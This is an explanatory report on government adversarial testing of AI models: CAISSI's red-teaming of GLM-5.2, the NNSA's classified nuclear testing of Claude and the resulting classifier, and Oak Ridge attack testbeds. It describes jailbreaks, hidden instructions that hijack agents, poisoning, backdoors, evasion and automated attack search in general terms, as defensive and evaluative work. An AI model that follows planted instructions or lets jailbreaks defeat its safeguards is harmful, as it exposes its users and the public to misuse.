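# Government AI security centres, classified test environments and public computing for AI research

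## Testing AI by attacking it, and why some tests are secret

Adversarial evaluation tests an AI system by attacking it or by playing a hostile user. The people or programs that play the attacker are called the red team. AI companies do much of this testing themselves, but governments also pay for it, and in 2023 the United States and Britain both set up centres for it. Britain's is now called the AI Security Institute. The American work takes place at the Department of Energy's national laboratories, at the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign signals intelligence and protects military networks, and at CAISSI, a testing centre within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A related programme, the National AI Research Resource, gives researchers computing time and data.

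Governments have several reasons to pay for such tests. Some harms, such as help with building a nuclear weapon, involve knowledge that most company employees may not lawfully hold, so a company cannot fully judge its own model's answers. Governments also buy AI systems for their armed forces and offices, and need to know whether an enemy could trick those systems. Finally, companies choose which of their own results to publish. For example, in June 2026 the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and run it. Z.ai published its own coding scores, but none for hacking, safeguards or resistance to hijacking. CAISSI tested all three and published the results on 8 July in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

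### What an attack can measure

Testers attack AI systems with three different aims, and a good result on one of them says little about the others.

One aim is to measure how much a model can help someone who wants to cause harm. To test hacking ability, CAISSI used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model received a vulnerable copy of the software and the patch that repairs it, and had to build the most powerful attack it could. A model earns flags for progress, from reproducing a crash to running code of the attacker's choice. GLM-5.2 captured 21.4% of the available flags, compared with 57.2% for Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic.

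Testers also check whether a model's safeguards work. These are the training, filters and monitoring that make a model refuse or block harmful requests. The testers still pose as hostile users, but they look for refusals and may try jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request so that the safeguards fail. CAISSI gave GLM-5.2 30 openly malicious hacking requests, first plainly and then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The model refused most of them both times. However, it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which call for attack code without stating a malicious purpose. CAISSI concluded that the safeguards do not fully prevent help with hacking when a request is not framed as obviously malicious.

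The remaining aim is to find out whether an attacker could fool, poison or copy an AI component that somebody else relies on. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a NIST classification of such attacks, treats these as separate threats. In evasion, the attacker alters an input so that the system misreads it. Researchers have used evasion to make image classifiers mistake stop signs for speed limit signs. In poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data or the model before it is used, sometimes planting a backdoor, a hidden trigger that later changes the model's behaviour. In model extraction, the attacker copies a model by studying its answers to many queries.

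Attackers can also hijack AI agents, which act through software tools such as email, by hiding instructions in a message or document that the agent reads while working for its user. CAISSI tests for this in a simulated office, where it plants hostile instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents. None of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. When an automated red team kept searching for new attacks, the model resisted for longer than the other open-weight models in the comparison, but not for as long as the closed American ones.

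The terminology for this kind of testing is not settled. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government testing institutes, uses "red-team testing" for probing that looks for vulnerabilities, and distinguishes it from automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a score. A benchmark of hacking ability still counts as adversarial evaluation in the broad sense, because the tester gives the model a hostile user's task.

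### The steps of a test

Testers begin with a threat scenario that sets out who the attacker is, what they want, and what skills and equipment they already have. A test based on a student who wants to grow a pathogen needs different questions from one based on a state weapons programme. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which accompanied draft guidance in January 2026, also puts defining objectives before choosing a benchmark.

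The testers then need access to the model. They can query it through the company's service, or run it on their own machines if they have the weights. In July 2026 CAISSI did both. It queried the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services, and it downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 and of models from another Chinese company, DeepSeek, to run on its own cloud servers. Holding the weights gives testers more control, but they have to make sure their copy behaves like the product. CAISSI ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its own users, and it checked the set-up by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores. It cautioned that Z.ai's own service might give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

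Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, testers send questions and read the answers. With grey-box access, they also see some internals, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words. With white-box access, they have full access, including the ability to train the model further. Charnock and colleagues argue that deeper access reduces false negatives, in which a test misses a dangerous ability that the model has.

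Testers have to remove a model's safeguards to measure its capabilities, because a refusal hides whether the model could have answered. System-level safeguards, such as filters that scan requests, are separate from the model, and the company can turn them off. Model-level safeguards are refusals trained into the weights, and removing them means altering the model. CAISSI ran its capability tests on Mythos Preview and two other American models with the system-level safeguards off, but left the trained refusals in place in every model. The scores may therefore understate what a determined attacker could get from an open-weight model, because anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals. For its safeguard tests, CAISSI used the American models as the public gets them.

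Testers also need a baseline to interpret a score. For a human baseline, one group of people attempts a task with the AI and another attempts it with ordinary tools such as a search engine. The difference between the groups' results is called the uplift. Such trials take time and volunteers, so testers often compare a model with earlier models instead. CAISSI judged GLM-5.2 similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and similar in hacking ability to Opus 4.6, from February 2026. Those models were about six and four months old when GLM-5.2 came out. Such comparisons are good enough to place a model among earlier ones, but they don't show how much harm a person could do with it.

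Some tests can be scored mechanically, for example by counting captured flags. Written answers need a grader, often another AI model with a list of points that a useful answer would contain. Counting refusals alone can mislead. Jailbreaks often reduced the relevant detail in GLM-5.2's answers, so an attacker who got past a refusal might still have learned less. To combine tests of unequal difficulty, CAISSI uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the same results. On CAISSI's scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so a lead of D points multiplies them by 10^(D/400). If the weaker model solves a task half the time (odds of 1 to 1), a model 400 points ahead has odds of 10 to 1 and solves it about 91% of the time.

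Testing ends with a report. CAISI published a 21-page report on GLM-5.2 with scores, error margins and settings. When a test uses secret material, the full report may go to only a few officials.

### Laboratories, secret information and classified rooms

The Department of Energy owns 17 national laboratories, several of which date back to the wartime project that built the atomic bomb. Contractors, mostly universities and companies, run all but one of them. Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia design US nuclear weapons, while others, such as Oak Ridge in Tennessee, work mainly on energy, materials and computing. The laboratories are useful for testing AI because they already have weapons scientists, very large computers and buildings approved for secret work. CAISI leads the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of agencies that tests models for national security risks. Ten of the laboratories took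 part from the start, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

The United States has two systems for keeping information secret. Under the general one, set by a presidential order, an official decides to classify a piece of information and assigns it a level based on the harm its release could do. The levels are Confidential for damage to national security, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage.

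Nuclear information comes under a separate law, the Atomic Energy Act. The Act defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, except data the government has removed from the category. Such information is secret from the moment of its creation, even if no official has marked it as secret, and lawyers call it "born secret". The government has applied the rule to people who never held a secret document. In 1979 it obtained a court order against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to print an article on the hydrogen bomb by a writer without a clearance. It dropped the case only after similar material had appeared elsewhere. On the same reading, a chatbot that pieced together a correct weapon design from public texts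 would have produced Restricted Data, and officials could not lawfully tell company staff without a clearance whether the design was right.

A facility counts as classified when its people, rooms and networks all meet government rules. Staff must have a clearance, which the government grants after a background investigation, and a need to know the particular information. The Department of Energy issues its own clearances, including Q, which gives access to Restricted Data up to Top Secret. Rooms must meet standards for locks, alarms and often soundproofing, and people leave their phones outside. The computers are on networks separate from the public internet.

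The separate network is probably the main practical obstacle to testing AI in such a room, because testers there cannot reach a company's public service. Somebody has to install a copy of the model on that network, either on government computers or in a commercial data centre that the government has approved for secrets, and the company has to trust that its weights will stay there. In May 2026, CAISSI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow testing in classified environments. It added that developers often hand over models with reduced or removed safeguards, which makes it more important where the copy is kept.

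### Why testers keep secrets, and what it costs

Secrecy is common outside classified rooms too. Testers have four main reasons for it, and each one limits what outsiders can check.

Some test questions reveal dangerous knowledge. A precise list of questions about a pathogen would show a reader which steps are difficult and which shortcuts are worth trying. CAISSI therefore describes its biology safeguards test in two sentences, without giving an example or the number of questions, and notes that the test scores compliance and detail but not accuracy, so an outside biologist cannot judge whether the questions are relevant to making a weapon or whether GLM-5.2's detailed answers were correct.

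The threat information behind a test may be secret because it comes from intelligence on real attackers or from weapons work. The National Security Agency's classified benchmark of hacking ability is an example. The public cannot tell whether that benchmark's threshold is too high or too low, so it has to rely on officials who can.

A company's model is also confidential, particularly before release. By May 2026 CAISSI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Companies have some reason to worry about giving evaluators access. Charnock and colleagues point out that the probabilities a model returns can let an outsider work out its size and architecture, and that evaluators who work for several companies may carry know-how from one to another. Confidentiality leaves evaluators with limited access and little time. Britain's AI Security Institute and the testing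 organisation Apollo had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers may also be unable to repeat a test later because the company has replaced the model.

Lastly, developers can train for a test they know, either on purpose or because its questions have leaked into the training data. Z.ai placed its GLM-5.2 model roughly between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but on PortBench, a CAISSI benchmark that is not public, it scored 41.7% against 60.7% for Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2 trailed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by about 6 percentage points on the public software benchmark that CAISSI ran, and by about 36 on PortBench. The tests differ in difficulty and in kind, so the larger gap on PortBench does not prove that GLM-5.2 had seen the public questions, but it shows why testers want test data that developers never see. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for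 Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) reported that NIST started a wider programme of this sort in the summer of 2026, which scores models on blind datasets. Outsiders cannot find mistakes in questions they cannot read, but testers can publish the questions once they retire the test.

Governments can also withhold results for other reasons. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems in a NIST exercise in Arlington, Virginia, and found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. NIST never published the study, reportedly because of political pressure (The Decoder, *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*). Developers could have used the findings to repair their systems.

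How much of the secrecy is avoidable depends on its source. Charnock and colleagues argue that companies could give evaluators far more access by borrowing confidentiality agreements, accounts that expire automatically, logs of every action and supervised reading rooms from other industries. They concede that some technical tools, such as sealed computing environments that let evaluators run tests without seeing the model's weights, are still awkward to operate. These measures address commercial secrets but don't help an outside scientist who wants to check a nuclear-related AI test. That scientist would need a clearance, and accepting one means giving up the right to tell the public what the test contained.

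### Five questions for comparing tests

Tests called red-teaming can differ greatly in who runs them, where the model is hosted, who attacks it, what stays secret, and who learns the result.

A fixed list of known attacks is cheap and easy to repeat, but real attackers keep looking for new methods and adapt them to the target. NIST therefore recommends competitions in which human red-teamers attack real models and defences, and CAISI has analysed the data from one large public contest together with Britain's AI Security Institute and the company Gray Swan. What testers can try depends largely on where the model runs, since those who can only use the company's service cannot alter the model. Whether a test leads to any change depends on who sees the results, because developers need a description of a weakness to repair it and customers need public results to avoid a weak product.

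### The renaming of autumn 2026

Several American bodies changed their names in autumn 2026, which made it harder to follow who runs a test. On 22 September President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake" (MeriTalk, *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*). On 29 September he signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*. It requires federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits, according to the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*.

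The new term has the same legal meaning as the old one, which is set by the existing statute's definition of artificial intelligence. That definition is far broader than what researchers usually mean by "superintelligence", a hypothetical machine superior to humans in nearly every field. The order does not require changes to earlier regulations, contracts or grants, and statutes keep their wording unless Congress amends them. But Trump gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* predicts mostly administrative effects in the near term, with possible trouble later if federal definitions diverge from those in state laws and international standards.

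The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The NSA's AI Security Center, founded in 2023, became the Super Intelligence Security Center (SISC). ExecutiveGov uses both new names in its account of guidance that the two centres wrote together. On 13 November the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office became the Super Intelligence Office, with its programmes unchanged, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*.

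Usage remains mixed. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep the term "artificial intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found both terms on federal websites in early December. For instance, the Department of Energy had announced awards for "Super Intelligence" in science, but half of the 12 projects on its list still had "AI" in their names.

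## The nuclear weapons agency and Anthropic's Claude

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, maintains the American nuclear stockpile, oversees the three weapons laboratories and tries to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. Its specialists can tell whether a description of a bomb is correct, but the law forbids them to discuss the details with anyone who lacks a clearance. Staff at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, could read whatever Claude wrote about nuclear weapons but could not judge how dangerous it was.

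Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) formed a partnership in February 2024, and in April NNSA staff began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic believed that this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. NNSA wanted to find out whether somebody could misuse Claude to develop a nuclear weapon, or a radiological one, which scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) made the work public in November. By then the red team had moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the pilot had funding and approval to run until February 2025. Anthropic had prepared Claude for government use through its partnership with Amazon's cloud business. Anthropic describes the test site only as "a secure environment", so it is unclear whether the model ran on Amazon's machines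 or the government's.

Anthropic did not release the findings, and it probably does not know them in full. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety report published with that model in May 2025, Anthropic runs no nuclear tests of its own and NNSA shares only "high-level metrics and guidance" with it. The card covers nuclear and radiological risk in one paragraph, with no results, and biological weapons in about a dozen pages. In one of the biological trials, small groups spent up to two days planning how to acquire a bioweapon. People with ordinary internet tools scored 25% on average, and people who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, about two and a half times as high. Readers can dispute that trial's grading or its groups of only 8 to 10 people, but they cannot tell how many people attacked Claude in the nuclear tests, what they asked, whether they tested it with its safeguards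 off, or whether any answer alarmed them.

### From secret knowledge to a list of warning signs

The red-teaming did lead to one product that Anthropic could describe in public. In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier that it had built with NNSA and the national laboratories. The classifier labels conversations about nuclear matters as harmless or worrying, much as a spam filter sorts email. A student's question about reactor engineering should count as harmless, as should a discussion of nuclear medicine or arms policy.

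NNSA could not give Anthropic its weapons knowledge, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. So NNSA drew on a year of red-teaming to write a list of indicators, which are signs that a conversation is about developing a weapon rather than about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic's staff. This probably works because an indicator can describe a suspicious question without containing the answer.

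Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the list into the classifier. For privacy reasons, they tested it on invented prompts rather than real conversations. Anthropic generated these from a smaller set of examples supplied by NNSA. The prompts, some worrying and some harmless, numbered more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran the classifier on them and sent the results to NNSA, which checked the labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier, and the two repeated the cycle.

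In Anthropic's reported test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons and raised no false alarms on the harmless prompts. Overall, it labelled 96.2% of prompts correctly.

### What a test with no false alarms can prove

Anthropic did not give the number of harmless prompts, but its percentages allow an estimate. Every error in the test was a missed weapons query. The classifier missed 5.2% of the worrying prompts and mislabelled 3.8% of all prompts, so worrying prompts made up about 73% of the test (3.8 / 5.2). A set of 300 would therefore contain roughly 220 worrying prompts, of which the classifier missed 11 or 12, and about 80 harmless ones.

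Eighty clean results are still compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as about 3.75%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If the classifier wrongly flags a harmless conversation with probability p, the chance that N harmless prompts all pass is (1 − p)^N, which is close to e^(−pN) when p is small. That chance falls to 5% when pN reaches about 3, so the upper limit on the false-alarm rate is about 3/N. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

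| Harmless prompts tested, none flagged | Highest plausible false-alarm rate | False alarms in a million harmless conversations, at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 3.75% | 37,500 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

The true rate could be far below the limit, or even zero. The difference matters a great deal to the people who review flagged conversations, because real attempts to build a bomb must be very rare. If there were a million harmless conversations on nuclear subjects and ten from people who want a weapon, the classifier should catch nine or ten of those people. With a false-alarm rate of zero, reviewers would receive only those nine or ten flags. At 3.75%, they would also receive 37,500 false ones, or about 4,000 for every real case. A test with 80 harmless prompts is too small to distinguish these two situations, so it can't support Anthropic's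 reading that the result suggests the system would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions.

The detection rate is less uncertain, because there were a larger number of worrying prompts. With 11 or 12 misses in about 220, the true rate for such prompts is probably between 91% and 97%.

Both calculations assume that the synthetic prompts resemble real conversations and that the classifier had not already adapted to them. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that Anthropic used the synthetic prompts to train and test the classifier. If the same prompts served both purposes, the scores would overstate how well the classifier handles new prompts. Anthropic called the figures preliminary.

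### The classifier in use

By August 2025 the classifier was monitoring part of Claude's traffic, as an experimental addition to the company's other safeguards. Anthropic did not say how much, which matters because a classifier that checks a tenth of all conversations can find only about a tenth of the dangerous ones, however accurate it is.

The classifier soon raised false alarms on real conversations, which it had not done in the test. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged some conversations that were only about those events. Anthropic recognised the mistakes with a second tool, hierarchical summarization, which reviews several flagged conversations together and so has more context. This second step makes a moderate false-alarm rate more tolerable because people have to review fewer harmless conversations. Anthropic did not report how many conversations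 the classifier had flagged or how many of the flags were wrong.

In one example Anthropic described, the classifier correctly flagged messages from the company's own red team, who were attacking Claude with deliberately worrying prompts as part of their routine work and did not know the classifier was running. This shows that the classifier works outside the set of invented prompts, but someone who wanted a weapon would presumably word their requests more carefully.

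Anthropic offered its approach to other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and suggested that they could build similar classifiers with NNSA. In an announcement about the Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, a programme to apply AI to science, Anthropic listed the classifier among the projects it wanted to build on with the department.

In February 2026, Anthropic fell out with the government because the Pentagon wanted unrestricted use of Claude and the company refused to drop its rules against mass surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. President Trump directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology and gave them six months to do so. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reports that an NNSA spokesperson confirmed the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all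 its uses of the company's technology.

That review threatened the supply of expertise behind the classifier, though not the classifier directly, since it runs on Anthropic's own systems. Without people who hold clearances, Anthropic cannot update the indicators as models and users change, or confirm difficult labels. But the break was not complete. By June, US intelligence agencies were using Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in highly secure government computer systems, according to an official quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities In Classified US Government Systems*.

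### Is there anything to leak?

A sceptic could still doubt that the tests found anything important. Anthropic had no lawful access to nuclear secrets, so Claude presumably learned none in training. If a red team asks Claude for secret design details and gets nothing useful, the reason may be its training data rather than its safeguards. On this view, the classifier mostly guards against answers that Claude could not have given.

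Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) wrote *Fission for Algorithms* for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies. The paper is about using language models to draft licensing papers for reactors, not about the classifier, but they also see the danger in the data. They argue that giving AI models access to sensitive nuclear data creates a new proliferation risk, because states or groups that lack the know-how might get it from the models. If they are right, a chatbot trained on public text is a smaller worry than a model with access to that data.

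People can work out a bomb design without access to leaked secrets. In the 1960s, Livermore asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information alone. They took about three years, and the laboratory judged the result credible. The question for NNSA is therefore whether Claude can shorten such work by collecting scattered public facts, correcting mistakes and doing calculations. Models can improve at this within a year, so a poor result for Claude 3 Sonnet would not show that its successors lack the ability, but it would still be a useful baseline.

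A nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which a chatbot can't supply, and sceptics can argue that design was never the hardest part. This is a strong argument against the idea that a chatbot could help a lone person build a bomb. It is weaker for a state that already has a nuclear programme and wants to save time. Anthropic's thresholds reflect this difference, with one for help to people with basic technical training and a higher one for help to state programmes with moderate resources. Without published results, outsiders can't tell which of these NNSA tested for.

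The other complaint is that the public has to take the tests and their results on trust. Both parties had reasons to be pleased with the outcome. Anthropic was seeking government business, and had launched a partnership with Palantir and Amazon to bring Claude to US intelligence agencies a week before it disclosed the nuclear tests. NNSA could show that it was dealing with a new threat. Defenders reply that a detailed report would tell a weapons designer which of Claude's answers were right, which is the kind of information NNSA exists to protect. That is a good reason to withhold the questions and answers, but not the number of testers, the state of the safeguards, or the 80 or so harmless prompts. Anthropic could publish those prompts, or a similar set, so that outsiders could measure the false-alarm rate themselves.

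The federal government also keeps details of non-nuclear AI tests secret. The White House finalised a voluntary scheme for testing frontier models by August 2026 but kept its contents confidential, and neither the government nor the companies have to release results or say who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

### The 2024 memorandum and what became of it

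For its first six months, the nuclear testing of Claude depended on an agreement between NNSA and Anthropic. In October 2024, a national security memorandum from President Biden's White House (2024) tried to make such testing a standing duty. It made the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute (renamed CAISI in 2025 and CAISSI in 2026) the main point of contact for companies that volunteered their models for testing, but left nuclear risk to the Department of Energy. The Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024) confirmed that NNSA would lead tests for nuclear risk for the whole government.

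The memorandum gave the department 120 days to "seek to develop" a capability for rapid, systematic testing of nuclear and radiological risks. The facilities had to support both classified and unclassified tests, and the classified tests could use Restricted Data and secret information about threats. The department was also to create automated evaluations and keep them up to date, build an interface for human red-teamers, and prepare the technical and legal means to move proprietary, open-weight and government models into its facilities quickly and securely.

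The department also had to complete a first evaluation of a frontier model within 180 days, and no more than 30 days after NNSA received the model at a suitable classification level. The testers were to examine the model both as delivered and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) or other changes that could improve its performance. This partly answers the sceptics, because a model that knows little as delivered might know a good deal after somebody with the weights has trained it on specialist literature, and a test of the unmodified model would miss that.

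Within 270 days, and every year after, the department had to send the President a report summarising each evaluation, judging whether the scientific methods behind the tests were good enough, and recommending any corrective action, such as steps to keep a model from disclosing Restricted Data in breach of the Atomic Energy Act. Agencies also had to share their results with the AI Safety Institute within 30 days, subject to the rules on classified information. Under these terms the findings would have reached the President and other agencies, but not the public.

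All three deadlines fell after Biden left office in January 2025. NNSA kept testing Claude through that year, so some of the capability existed. Because the annual reports were internal, outsiders cannot tell whether the department delivered any. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded the 2024 memorandum and replaced it with instructions mainly about adopting AI. Its public text has no clause on nuclear-risk testing, but it also ordered a classified annex.

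NNSA can test a model without a presidential memorandum, as its earlier work with Anthropic showed. But no published order still requires the Department of Energy to evaluate a new frontier model within a month of receiving it, test modified versions, or report its findings to the President each year. Companies can agree to classified testing, as three did in their May 2026 agreements with the Commerce Department's testing centre.

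### Running a model on a weapons computer

While one part of NNSA studied how Claude might help an enemy build a weapon, its laboratories began to use frontier models for their own work. In August 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado, one of its supercomputers, was running OpenAI's o3, a model that works through a problem in steps before answering. Venado entered service in 2024 with 2,560 of Nvidia's combined processor and graphics chips, and was the 19th-fastest computer in the world at the time of the announcement. It spent its first year on open science, such as materials research, and moved to a classified network in 2025. Scientists at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia share it. Their planned work included studies of safeguards against biological threats and of how plutonium ages, which affects whether old warheads will still work. NNSA (2025) added that it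 was using its computers to support AI in analysing diagnostic data, designing experiments and running its facilities.

Venado and the Claude tests both put a commercial model in a secure government setting, but the risks differ. Red-teamers testing Claude pose as hostile users to find out what harmful information the model might produce. Weapons scientists on Venado are legitimate users who want the fullest possible answers, and the concern is that both their questions and the answers may contain secrets. OpenAI also takes a risk, because it has to trust the laboratory with a copy of its weights. Testing for one kind of risk doesn't replace testing for the other. A model that gives a terrorist no help could still mislead a physicist about the condition of a warhead, and NNSA's results for Claude don't show how reliable o3 is.

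Livermore has gone further in using Claude day to day. Anthropic announced that the laboratory was extending Claude to its entire workforce, about 10,000 people, for research that includes nuclear deterrence. The laboratory system that helped assess Claude's dangers also became a large customer.

*A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gives the fullest account of the security concerns. It points out that the laboratories keep classified weapons systems on networks cut off from the internet, which protects them well though not perfectly. The unclassified computers, cloud services and data stores where laboratories and companies work together are easier to attack. More partners give attackers more ways to get in, and some partners have weaker security than others. Silk Typhoon, a Chinese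 state-linked group, has already used stolen access keys and cloud accounts to take data from valuable targets.

Such a thief would want unreleased model weights, among other things. CSIS also warns that a spy who breaks into a shared system only to steal a company's model might appear to be scouting the nuclear arsenal, and that Washington might respond far more harshly than it would to ordinary commercial theft. CSIS concedes that the prospect of a harsher response could also deter some attackers. These scenarios are hypothetical, not reports of a break-in at the laboratories. They apply less to Venado, which is on a classified network, than to the open systems that surround such projects.

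The concern raised by Guerra and Khlaaf becomes more pressing if laboratories move from asking a model questions to training one on their data. Training changes a model's weights, unlike typing a question into o3. A model trained on Restricted Data might reveal some of it to anyone able to query it, so its weights would presumably need the same protection as the documents. Congress has given the Department of Energy $150 million to have its laboratories work with industry on AI models for science, and the laboratories' archives and simulations are much of what attracts the companies. CSIS recommends strictly checking the identity of anyone who uses the shared data and never letting the most sensitive information leave the laboratories.

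## AI attack testbeds at the Oak Ridge and Livermore laboratories

NNSA tested Claude to learn how much a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Other teams at the national laboratories mostly study attacks on AI systems themselves, in which someone fools, jailbreaks or takes over a model that a utility or agency relies on. They build testbeds, which are reusable sets of hardware, software and data for running the same kinds of test on many systems. Oak Ridge has worked mainly on the speed and variety of the attacks, and Lawrence Livermore on AI for the power grid.

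### Oak Ridge's Center for AI Security Research

Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) founded its Center for AI Security Research, or CAISER, in September 2023. It is separate from the similarly named CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. ORNL's launch announcement named two federal partners, the Air Force Research Laboratory's Information Directorate and the Department of Homeland Security's science and technology arm. GovCIO Media & Research's *DOE Accelerates AI Research to Defend Critical Infrastructure* also lists the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds high-risk military research, as a partner. CAISER began with four fields in which the laboratory already had experts: cybersecurity, biometrics such as face recognition, the analysis of satellite images and maps, and nuclear nonproliferation. Agencies that adopt AI tools in these fields want assurance that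 the tools can withstand attacks.

ORNL's public accounts of CAISER include neither a budget nor a headcount, but CAISER looks more like a shared programme for researchers from several groups than a separate institute. Its founding director, Edmon Begoli, also headed an existing section of the laboratory, and other members work in groups for data science or sensor analysis. The laboratory paid for one of CAISER's tools with money it sets aside for its own research ideas.

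The centre offers "end-to-end" assessments, which, according to ORNL's *Securing the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, cover the hardware and software around a model, the supply chain of its data, its connections to physical equipment, and the people who work with it. For a system that searches satellite images for new buildings at a nuclear site, a test of the model alone would show whether small changes to an image can hide a building. But an attacker might find it easier to slip altered images into the model's training data, or to rely on an analyst who has stopped checking the model's answers.

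Attackers can also target the software that opens the images. ORNL's *AI researchers are challenging the science behind securing AI systems* describes a CAISER meeting where one topic was polyglot files, which contain two file types at once. A security scanner might treat such a file as a harmless picture while another program runs it as code. Even thorough testing of the image model would not reveal this.

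CAISER tests AI-powered cyber defences in the laboratory's cyber range, a simulated computer network where researchers can practise attacks and watch malware spread. It also works with ORNL's robotics researchers on AI for drones and vehicles. ORNL's description gives no example of a completed end-to-end assessment, so outsiders can't tell how often CAISER examines all the parts of a single system.

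### Attacks made by hand

Lantern, an earlier CAISER tool, helps a person craft one attack at a time. Young, Brogan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lantern* that academic studies usually measure the wrong thing for this purpose, because they report how often an attack succeeds across thousands of images. A real attacker may have a single image, such as a photograph of themselves that they do not want matched to the one in a database, and can keep adjusting the attack until it works on that image and still looks natural.

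A Lantern user chooses a model, an image and an attack, marks the part of the image that the attack may change, and adjusts the attack's settings. The tool displays the original image, the altered version and the difference between them. In one example, the user tries to make a model mistake a minivan for a sports car by changing only the bumper. In another, the user attacks a face recognition model. One setting, called epsilon, limits how much the attack may change the image. Above 0.1, the altered faces are visibly noisy, so the user has to try other settings, such as a different way of measuring the size of the change.

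This criticism of average success rates is fair, since a face recognition system that resists 99% of attacks may still admit an attacker who spent a week on it. But crafting attacks by hand takes time. Begoli told GovCIO Media & Research that assessments take people many months, while an agency may have to put a system into use within a month. CAISER built Photon, which ExecutiveGov reported on in March 2026, to speed up the work.

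### How Photon searches for attacks

Photon is based on DeepHyper, a program for tuning neural networks. Before training a network, engineers choose settings called hyperparameters, such as how fast it learns. Testing one combination can take hours, so they cannot try them all. DeepHyper uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a fast statistical model, the surrogate, to the results so far and uses it to predict which untried settings are worth testing. *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models* (2023) used DeepHyper to find the best way to split the training of a language model among many chips. The search ran on 128 nodes of the Frontier supercomputer, with 16 nodes per trial, so it could run eight trials at a time.

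DeepHyper normally searches for the settings with which a neural network performs best. For Photon, CAISER changed its goal to finding the attack settings that do the most harm. Other researchers had already used DeepHyper in a similar way. *Network Cascade Vulnerability using Constrained Bayesian Optimization* (2023) describes using it to search for the line limits that would lead to the most severe cascade of failures in a network.

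ORNL's *Photon framework scales AI vulnerability discovery* outlines the search. Photon first tries attacks from the scientific literature on the target model. It then refines the attacks that work while exploring the model for new weaknesses to refine. Several attack agents run at once and share their findings, so when one finds an effective attack, the others can improve their own. The cycle continues until the model's performance stops getting worse.

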